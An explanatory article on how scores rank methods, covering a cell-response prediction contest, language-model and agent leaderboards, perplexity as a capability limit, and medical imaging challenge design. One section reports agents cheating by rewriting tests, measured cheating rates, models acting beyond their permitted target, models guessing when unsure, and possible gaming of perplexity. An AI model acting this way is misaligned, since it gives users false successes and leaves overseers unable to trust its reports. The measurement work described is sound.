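Biologists often cannot run experiments on the cells they care about most, such as rare cells or diseased ones that do not grow well in the laboratory. Arc therefore wanted models that could predict how a type of cell would respond even when their training data included no responses from that type. The public leaderboard used three other cell lines.

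DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives the results from November:

| Place | Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab | 0.4399 | The company's own experiments in more than 200 cell lines |
| 2nd | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 datasets collected from 128 studies |
| 3rd | X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells |

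The gap between first and second was 0.1051, while places two to seven lay within 0.0198 of one another. Entries had to contain individual cells, so teams needed a way to turn a predicted average into a varied population. DeepTech reports that Arc found that changing this step while keeping the averages fixed could move the score by 0.004. That is about twice the gap between third and fourth place but only a small fraction of Illumina's lead, so Illumina is the clear winner under this score, but the order just below it is unclear.

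The public leaderboard predicted the final ranking fairly well overall. Scores on the two sets of cell lines correlated strongly across 638 teams. The order changed more among the top 20, where FlowState rose from fifth to second.

The leading teams whose methods DeepTech describes all looked up what happened when biologists silenced each test gene in other cells, then adjusted the result to the new cell. They could do this because public data already covered almost all of the 300 test genes, with 277 silenced in K562 cells and 298 in two other lines. Even Xaira's team combined its foundation model with measured responses and corrected the result statistically.

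Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, the collection of experiments behind its entry. But the team also had a careful method for deciding how much to trust each past experiment, and the score doesn't show how much the data and the method each contributed. FlowState's second place shows that a team without a laboratory could do well with public data, but the two teams would have to use the same data to show whose method was better.

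### What the broader panel fixed and what it still hid

Arc's analysis after the contest, as DeepTech reports it, found two weaknesses in the leading models. One was that they had learned how cells in general respond when a gene is silenced, but had largely missed how the response differs between cell types. In the experiments, responses to silencing the same gene had a similarity of 0.55 across cell lines. In the predictions of the ten best models on the public leaderboard, the similarity was between 0.77 and 0.89.

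Noise may account for some of this gap. Random measurement error makes two real responses look less alike than they are, while predictions are usually smoother. If the similarity is a correlation and each experiment would correlate at 0.7 with a repeat of itself, a measured value of 0.55 would imply a true similarity of 0.55 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.79, which is within the models' range. DeepTech does not say whether Arc corrected for noise, so the size of the weakness is uncertain.

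The second weakness, which is harder to excuse, is that the models predicted too many changed genes. On the public leaderboard's cell lines, silencing a gene typically changed the expression of 22 to 44 others. Illumina's model predicted about 500 changed genes in the median case, and X-team's predicted between 122 and 136. Even if Illumina's 500 included all 44 real changes, fewer than one in eleven would be correct. A biologist who used that list to choose follow-up experiments would mostly test genes that the silencing had not affected.

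Under the 2025 rule, these surplus genes would not have lowered the score, because the program discarded all but the strongest predictions. A similar rule in 2026 would explain how the winner could predict so many without losing points. Another explanation is that if a model generates cells that vary too little, the statistical test will classify tiny shifts in the average as clear changes. Either way, the entry with the highest score on six metrics was further from the experiment on this measure than the third-place entry.

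A single total also hid differences between the cell lines. In U-87MG, a brain tumour cell line, the median perturbation changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines of the final test. The models did markedly worse on U-87MG. A laboratory that studies brain tumours would learn little from the combined score about how well the models would work on its own cells.

How much the broader panel helped is unclear. DeepTech's account of the 2026 contest describes teams transferring and weighting real measurements, as Arc had hoped, and mentions nothing like the scaling and logarithm tricks of 2025. But Team Outlier had already transferred measurements in 2025, and teams in 2026 had little else to start from because they had no training data from the test cells. The new task could have produced the same shift under the old metrics. Scoring the 2026 entries with the 2025 formula,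 and the 2025 entries with the new panel, would show how much the choice of metrics changes the rankings.

David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that current models add little information beyond a direct measurement from another cell line. This suggests a more demanding baseline than the average response. For each silenced gene, organisers could copy the measured effect from K562 or another well-studied line and give models credit only for improving on it. They could also apply the idea behind PDS across cell types, by checking whether a prediction for a tumour cell is closer to that cell's response than to the response of a different cell type with the same gene silenced. A model that gives every cell type the same answer would score no better than chance on this test.

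## Leaderboards for language models and AI agents: what one score leaves out

Language models answer questions, write code and, as agents, carry out long tasks with software tools. Buyers and developers compare them on public leaderboards that combine results from many kinds of work into one score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. When the fifth version launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but six models each led at least one test.

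Such an index has the same problems with weights and units as any combined score. Test designers must also decide how much credit to give for "I don't know" and whether a task counts as done if the agent cheated.

### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule rewards guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60 of the answers. If it leaves the rest blank, it scores 60. If it guesses at random on the other 40, it averages 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule, abstaining never has the best expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

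Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, which reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

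The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability *p* expects

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t* and solve:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Right-or-wrong grading corresponds to a threshold of zero. The formula is the same odds calculation that converted a doctor's 10% biopsy threshold into a nine-to-one weighting of the two possible errors.

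Some school examinations deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to go further and state a confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a small penalty favors models that answer more often and a large one favors models that abstain more often, so the designer's choice of penalty decides the ranking. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by changing how often it answers. Testers could also check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises, which would test its calibration without requiring it to state probabilities.

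"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends penalizing wrong answers in the main benchmarks, not only in separate tests of false statements. Otherwise, a model that never guesses when unsure would still lose to models that do on most of the leaderboards developers watch.

The proof shows that the grading rewards guessing when unsure, but not how much of this guessing results from the grading. Developers who face the same leaderboards have produced models that guess at very different rates, so grading cannot be the whole explanation.

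### Three measures of the same answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model then sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). Three metrics use these counts:

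$$\text{Net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Guessing rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The firm calls the last one the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and missing answers. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

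In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their guessing rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth.

Models have improved a lot since then. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised set of questions. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The two values marked with an asterisk follow from the other figures in their rows.

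| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 68% | about 69%* | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | about 65%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | 46 |

A different model leads on each metric. Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, Argon guesses least, and Carbon scores highest when each wrong answer subtracts one point.

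The winner depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the models' answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would lead with a penalty below about 0.6 points, Carbon would lead from there up to 4 or 5 points, and Argon would lead above that. At a penalty of 4 or 5 points, answering is worthwhile only if a model is at least roughly 80% confident. A lawyer who has to check every citation might therefore prefer Argon, although it answers fewer questions correctly. But the instructions did not mention a penalty, and the other models might have abstained more often if they had.

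OpenAI's models guess more than Google's. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on 51% at maximum effort. Astra's rate was 50% in October. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

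GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless gained five points on the overall index and ranked second. Accuracy on the knowledge test makes up 10% of that index, and avoiding guesses makes up 5%. If the firm subtracts the guessing rate from 100% to score the second part, the rise in that rate from 50% to 59% lowered Astra's total by less than half a point. Even a fall from 59% to 4% would add less than three points. A reader who sees only the total would not notice either change.

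The guessing rate can also mislead when accuracy changes. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its guessing rate is 50%, because 30 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly were errors. If a later version learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, the rate rises to 75% (30 of 40), even though users get no more wrong answers than before. The share of all questions answered wrongly does not have this problem. It is about 17% for Opus 5.5 and 4–5% for Carbon.

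### One success in eight tries or eight in eight

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } k) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of eight independent tries, it has a 99.9997% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 17% chance of succeeding every time. One success is enough for a programmer who can run the agent eight times and test each result automatically, but a company that uses an agent to process customers' refunds needs it to work every time.

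An average success rate does not determine either figure when tasks differ in difficulty. Consider two agents that both succeed in 80% of tries:

| Agent | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | over 99.99% | 17% |
| Always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% |

The second agent is much easier to use safely, because a company can find out which tasks it solves and give it only those. To distinguish the two agents, testers have to run each task several times and publish the results for each one.

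Some benchmarks give no partial credit within a task. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, an agent passes a task only if its work passes every check. If a task had ten independent checks and an agent passed each one 95% of the time, it would pass the task only about 60% of the time. This rule makes sense for an analysis that one error would ruin, but it gives a nearly finished task the same score as one the agent never started.

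Artificial Analysis also used repeated success to choose questions for its index. It began with 70 research-level physics problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can also solve the 30 removed problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing those problems therefore nearly doubles the gap between the two models. It also nearly doubles the influence of physics on the index, although the stated weight of physics stays the same.

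### What a 50% time horizon hides

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises agents' abilities by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

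The horizon is one point on a curve. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives a length of *h* × 4^(−1/β). With a horizon of 27 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. With β = 0.5, the 80% length is only 1.7 hours. These slopes are illustrative, but they show that two models with the same horizon can differ fourfold in the work they do fairly reliably.

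The 50% success level is convenient for research on how fast AI is advancing, because a model's results are most informative where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. An employer also needs to know how much harm the failures would do and whether anyone would notice them. An agent that returns wrong but finished-looking work can do more harm than one that stops and asks for help.

### Finishing a task by cheating

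Agents themselves can also game a metric by completing a task in a way the user would reject. If a programmer asks an agent to repair software until all the tests pass, it might rewrite the tests instead. A scoring program that checks only whether the tests pass would record a success.

The security company Gray Swan measures such behaviour directly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December. It placed agents in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which they cheated:

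| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A completion score hides these differences because it counts honest and dishonest successes together. Suppose one agent honestly completes 70 of 100 tasks, while another completes 75 but cheats on 20 of them. The second agent has the higher completion score but only 55 honest successes. A cheating rate alone is also inadequate because it leaves out how many tasks an agent completes, so an agent that refuses every task would have a perfect rate. Testers therefore need both numbers, preferably from the same runs.

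Good conduct on one test also does not guarantee good conduct on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it guessed on most of the factual questions it could not answer. OpenAI built a different test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These results cannot be compared with Gray Swan's because the models, situations and definitions of misconduct differ.

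Other designers include conduct in the main score. AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, counts the objectives an agent completes without breaking the rules it was given. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document that meets every listed requirement still scores zero if it contains a serious false statement. This penalizes misconduct, but readers can't tell from the single score whether an agent lacked skill or behaved badly.

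### Automatic scores against human reviewers

Software tests check what code does, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read and extend the code. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Code from an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules.

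A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real software faults. Four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected some human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate for this inconsistency. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after criticism, so the result is better evidence about the benchmark's scores than about what agents could achieve with feedback.

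Both studies used models that are now old, but newer tests use the stricter standard. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks and grades each attempt on whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46% in October 2026.

In machine translation, developers could optimise for the automatic metric. WMT, an annual translation contest, covered 30 language pairs in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave an automatic ranking and warned that it might favour systems that produce several translations and use an automatic quality score to choose among them. Professional annotators then marked errors and rated translations for about half of the language pairs. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT had led the automatic ranking for most pairs, but the human raters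 most often placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group.

When a system picks the translation with the highest metric score from many candidates, part of its advantage disappears under human rating, because a high score can reflect either a good translation or an error in the metric. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary equally. About half of the system's advantage in score is then error, which human raters do not share.

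Human judgement also has faults. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on how researchers evaluate language technology. Recurring complaints included inconsistent criteria, differences in raters' expertise, and rankings that change when the evaluation is repeated.

The votes on LMArena show some of these faults. Visitors to the site compare two anonymous models' answers to the same request and choose the better one or declare a tie. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They selected mathematics problems with a definite answer, had two language models check the responses, and kept 2,143 pairs on which both agreed. In 23% of these pairs, only one response was correct. Voters chose it 74% of the time, and their mistakes were most visible on precise calculations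 such as taxes and square roots.

When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Style probably explains many of these choices, and a clear explanation does help a student. Other votes look arbitrary. When the prompt was a simple greeting, as it was more than 1,000 times, the models' replies often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time.

### Rankings with weights chosen by the user

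The mix of requests also affects LMArena's ranking. Jung and colleagues sorted the requests into 53 mid-level topics and found that about 30% were about software and AI. They then ranked the models on each topic. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics.

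Jung and colleagues therefore built a leaderboard that lets users select topics, exclude irrelevant subtopics, and give extra weight to the most important ones. The program immediately recalculates each model's win rate and ranking. Users can also open the original requests to check that a topic contains what its name suggests.

The ranking on the Intelligence Index also depends on how its tests are weighted. In October 2026, when science counted for 25% of the score, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point. Astra scored higher on both science tests, 63% to 59% and 72% to 61%. Based on the published scores, raising the weight of science to roughly 35% and reducing the other weights in proportion would put Astra first. A research laboratory and a software company could reasonably disagree about which model is better.

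Ten people who worked with AI or had studied it tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, each choosing a model for a particular job. One had expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another saw a model with a 100% win rate in mathematics education but ignored it because the rate was based on few votes. A third added related topics to get a larger sample.

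The study shows that people can use the tool thoughtfully, but it did not test whether they chose better models as a result. Narrow topics have few votes per model, so a ranking tailored to one user is more affected by chance. Users could also keep adjusting the weights until their favourite model ranks first. Weighting cannot correct the votes themselves, so someone who gives mathematics double weight also doubles the influence of voters who preferred a wrong answer. Jung and colleagues suggest that future versions should let users choose the metric too, for example correctness for mathematics and preference for creative writing.

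### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using a metric to set limits on AI models rather than to rank them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on how far models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric.

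Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, it is

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word after reading the words before it. The expression in brackets is the average log loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower values are better. In practice, models divide text into pieces that may be shorter than words, and different models divide it differently, so a fair comparison has to put them on a common unit such as the character.

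Perplexity has some advantages as a common limit. Companies can calculate it on any text without writing tasks or grading answers, and it changes smoothly as models improve. By contrast, scores on a test of difficult problems can stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI on measurement. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. An agent's success also depends on how it plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes, and a model can improve at these without getting better at predicting text.

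Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, developers would want a score that understates their model's ability, the opposite of what they want on a leaderboard. A company could get one by making its model predict certain kinds of text badly while leaving its useful abilities intact.

Kaplan's third objection was that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The limit would restrict training that improves text prediction, but a company at the limit could continue reinforcement learning and produce a much more capable agent with the same perplexity.

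## Expert guidance: choosing metrics from the scientific question

Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 biomedical imaging competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the choice followed common practice in the field. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) adds that the organisers of more than half of them gave no reason.

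Organisers who want to check a popular metric for known problems face a large and scattered literature. When Reinke and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the limitations of common metrics, the median search returned 22,100 results. They responded with an illustrated catalogue of pitfalls. Many of them also wrote Metrics Reloaded, a companion guide to which metrics to use when.

### How 73 experts built Metrics Reloaded

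In *Metrics Reloaded* (2022; final journal version 2024), Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues describe decision trees for choosing metrics that suit the features of a task. They used the Delphi method, in which experts separately answer repeated rounds of questionnaires and receive feedback on everyone's answers between rounds.

The panel began in 2020 with 30 specialists in biomedical image analysis and grew to 73 people from 18 countries. Two-thirds had a technical background, 7% clinical, 3% biological and the rest mixed. Over about two years they held five workshops and answered nine surveys. Small groups drafted rules for each type of task, a core team merged the drafts, and members tested them with their research groups. The core team then published a draft and invited comments on social media, and 186 people responded. Their most prominent contribution was expected cost, a metric from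 speech recognition that weights each kind of error by the harm it does.

In the final vote, each of the ten parts of the framework needed more than 75% agreement, and none had more than 7% of votes against it. The part on calibration was the hardest to agree on. Some members doubted that separate calibration metrics were useful, because a well-calibrated model can still misstate an individual patient's risk. They preferred proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. The core team revised this part twice before all but one member accepted it.

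A user of the framework starts by filling in a "problem fingerprint", a checklist of features that affect the choice of metric. The first item is the type of task: labelling a whole image, labelling every pixel, finding objects, or finding and outlining each object separately. Later items ask, for example:

- whether the boundary, the volume or the centre of a structure matters most
- how small the structures are compared with the pixels
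- whether one kind of error is worse than another
- how much experts disagree about the right answer
- whether some images contain nothing to find.

The answers determine the path through the decision trees. Planning radiotherapy requires exact outlines, while tracking cells mainly requires their centres, so Maier-Hein and colleagues would score the two tasks differently even though the same neural network could do both. They also warn against choosing a metric based on the training method. If a team trains its network to raise the Dice score, that does not give organisers a reason to rank entries by Dice.

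### What agreement among experts can establish

The vote shows that specialists from several fields accepted the same rules after long argument. This process can catch mistakes that one field has stopped noticing, and it brought in a metric that most imaging researchers did not know. But the process can't show that challenges designed this way select methods that work better for patients. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent list of best metrics to check their recommendations against. They relied on the panel, the public comments and a series of worked examples. The high agreement also partly reflects the procedure, since the core team revised the text in response to objections and the voters were its co-authors.

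Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving the same task to several independent groups and seeing whether they choose the same metrics when they use the checklist. They could also re-score past challenges with the recommended metrics and check whether the new winners do better in clinical use.

Since 2024, work on the framework has mostly widened its reach. In 2025, Reinke and colleagues described an online tool, shortcuts for 21 common uses, and work on extending the guidance to surgery and to image reconstruction and synthesis. Challenges still do not always follow the guidance. The liver tumour challenge TriALS, reported in 2026, ranked teams on both Dice and a near-duplicate of it, although Metrics Reloaded advises against combining closely related metrics. Outside medicine, Zakharova and colleagues criticise rankings based on simple averages. They report that a 2026 contest on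 detecting illegal waste dumping used the ranking methods of Piérard and colleagues, who devised the Tile.

### Eight steps from a question to a ranking

The following steps combine the advice of Metrics Reloaded and Pavão with lessons from the contests in earlier sections:

1. State the decision that the result will inform.
2. List the errors that matter and what each one costs.
3. Choose metrics that do not restate one another.
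4. Before launch, score trivial baselines, repeated measurements and deliberately damaged predictions.
5. Fix the ranking scheme, including the treatment of ties and missing results.
6. Resample the test cases to see how stable the ranking is.
7. Publish every entry's result on every case.
8. Decide in advance what to do if someone finds a flaw in the scoring.

Multiple sclerosis leaves small areas of damage, or lesions, in the brain, and patients have regular brain scans while they take a drug for it. A new challenge might give teams two scans of each patient, taken a year apart, and ask them to outline every lesion that is new on the second. The results would help doctors decide whether to keep the patient on the same drug.

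The organisers first have to define what counts as a new lesion. Zakharova and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "how many people entered the scene?" A person who leaves and comes back counts twice if the question is about entrances, but once if it is about different people. Similarly, two new lesions that touch could count as one or two, and growth of an old lesion could count as a new lesion or not. Teams that interpret the definition differently would get different scores from equally good methods.

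The next question is how bad each error is. Missing a new lesion could leave a patient on a drug that is failing. A false lesion takes up a neurologist's time and might lead to an unnecessary change of drug. If neurologists would want to check any mark with at least a 20% chance of being a real lesion, then a missed lesion is four times as bad as a false one, by the same odds calculation as for the biopsy threshold. A slightly inaccurate outline matters much less for this decision.

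### Which metrics survive

Dice and intersection over union are unsuitable when computed over the whole scan, because large lesions dominate both scores. Accuracy and specificity over voxels (three-dimensional pixels) are worse, because a blank prediction would score close to 100%. Accuracy, specificity and the ROC area are also unsuitable when counting lesions instead of voxels, because there is no natural number of "lesions correctly not marked". The Hausdorff distance is a poor choice too, because one falsely marked speck far from any lesion can determine the whole score.

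For finding objects, Metrics Reloaded suggests a version of F1 that allows for unequal costs:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{TP}}{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{TP} + \beta^2\,\text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

Here TP is the number of lesions found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false lesions. Setting β to 2 gives FN four times the weight of FP in the formula, but how many false lesions offset one more lesion found depends on how well the method is already doing. For a method that has found five of ten lesions with no false ones, finding a sixth offsets eight false lesions rather than four. *F* is also undefined when a patient has no new lesions and the method correctly marks none, and many patients on an effective drug will have no new lesions.

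A simple weighted count avoids both problems:

$$\text{Weighted errors} = 4 \times \text{missed lesions} + \text{false lesions}$$

The organisers calculate this for each patient and average over patients. They also have to decide when a mark counts as finding a lesion. A strict rule would unfairly penalise marks on small lesions, where moving an outline by one voxel can halve the Dice score. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold for small structures. The organisers could require an intersection over union of only 0.1 and let each mark match at most one lesion, so that a team cannot get credit for five lesions by drawing one large blob around them.

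Outline quality needs its own metric. For small structures whose edges experts draw differently, the framework recommends replacing Dice with a boundary metric such as normalised surface distance (NSD), calculated separately for each lesion found. The organisers can set its tolerance from the typical gap between two experts' outlines. But NSD is also unreliable when a lesion is about as small as the tolerance. For example, with a tolerance of 1.5 voxels, marking only the middle voxel of a three-by-three-voxel lesion on a single slice gives a perfect NSD. The organisers should therefore score outlines only for lesions clearly larger than the tolerance.

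Organisers can check for redundant metrics by ranking pilot entries on each candidate and comparing the rankings. Pavão did this with the models from an earlier contest on 66 datasets, and found that F1 and the Jaccard score, another name for intersection over union, gave very similar rankings. If two metrics rank the pilot entries similarly, the organisers should check the formulas to see whether the metrics must always agree or just happened to agree on those entries.

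### Scoring bad predictions on purpose

Suppose a patient has one new 1,000-voxel lesion and nine new 10-voxel lesions. The table shows how five flawed predictions would score.

| Prediction | Dice, whole scan | Weighted errors | Error in total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines the large lesion perfectly, misses the other nine | 0.96 | 36 | −8% |
| Finds all ten, but covers only 70% of each | 0.82 | 0 | −30% |
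| Outlines all ten perfectly, adds ten false specks of 3 voxels | 0.99 | 10 | +3% |
| Makes ten marks with the right total volume, all in the wrong place | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Marks nothing | 0 | 40 | −100% |

The second prediction is the most useful to the neurologist because it shows every new lesion and no false ones. It has the best weighted error count but a much lower Dice score than the first and third. Organisers can make such a table by using a short program to add errors to the expert outlines, then asking neurologists to rank the results by usefulness. A metric that ranks them very differently from the neurologists measures the wrong thing.

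The organisers should also score trivial entries, such as one that marks nothing, on the whole test set. For example, a test set might have 100 patients, 60 with no new lesions and 40 with a total of 120. Under the neurologists' stated weights, marking nothing gives a penalty of 4 × 120 = 480, or 4.8 per patient. A method that finds 90 of the lesions and marks 100 false ones has a penalty of 2.2 per patient. Another method finds 110 lesions but marks 500 false ones. Its sensitivity is 92%, but its penalty is 5.4 per patient, which is worse than marking nothing.

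Repeated measurements show how good a score could reasonably be. A second expert can outline the same scans, and the organisers can score these outlines as if they were an entry. If the second expert averages 1.5 weighted errors per patient, an entry that averages 1.4 may only have learned the first expert's habits. Some patients could also have two scans within a week. Hardly any new lesions would form in that time, so nearly every new lesion an entry marked would be a false positive.

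### Fixing and testing the ranking

If a team's software crashes on a patient with no new lesions and the organisers count the missing result as finding no lesions, the team gets a perfect score for that patient. The organisers should instead give missing results a fixed penalty, such as the score for missing every lesion and reporting ten false ones. Some methods also give different results each time they run. Pavão describes contests in which organisers ran the code several times and kept the worst result, which encouraged teams to make their methods consistent.

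Both scans of a patient must go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, as Pavão warns for images in general, a method may recognise the patient instead of the disease.

The organisers can then use challengeR to estimate how stable the ranking is. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* shows why this matters with two simulated contests that produced identical final rankings. Each had five methods and 50 test cases. In one contest, every method's scores fell in a separate range, so the order was beyond doubt. In the other, all the scores came from the same random process, so the differences between methods were due to chance.

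Bootstrapping, which recalculates the ranking on redrawn test cases, distinguishes the two contests. In the first, the order never changed, while in the second the methods kept swapping places. The software can also show how often each method came first on individual cases. For the lesion challenge, the organisers should redraw patients instead of lesions, because lesions in the same brain are not independent.

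A pilot study can show how many patients the challenge needs. Suppose the difference between two entries' weighted errors varies between patients with a standard deviation of 3. With 50 patients, the margin of error on their average difference is about 0.83, and with 200 it is about 0.42. Pavão also points out that the more teams enter, the greater the chance that the winner was just lucky, and calls this "organizer overfitting".

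After the contest, the organisers should publish the number of lesions found, missed and falsely marked for every entry and patient, along with the outline scores. Anyone who thinks a missed lesion is ten times as bad as a false one could then recalculate the ranking. According to the paper on challengeR, which covered 83 medical imaging challenges with results in journals, 27% of the papers gave only final ranks or summary figures.

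The plan for handling flaws should distinguish coding errors from poor formulas. If the scoring code does not follow the published formula, the organisers correct the code and let teams resubmit. If the code is correct but the formula turns out to be poor, they keep it for the prizes and publish a second ranking beside it. This rule would have prevented a change like the rescaling of one metric after the deadline in the low-field MRI challenge. It works best if the organisers release the scoring code early and invite people to look for flaws in it during a trial period. Someone who cannot see the teams' names should decide which case applies.

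### If the question is total lesion volume

A drug company might run the same challenge to measure whether a drug slows the growth of diseased tissue across a whole trial. The scans and networks could stay the same, but the total volume of lesions would matter more than their number.

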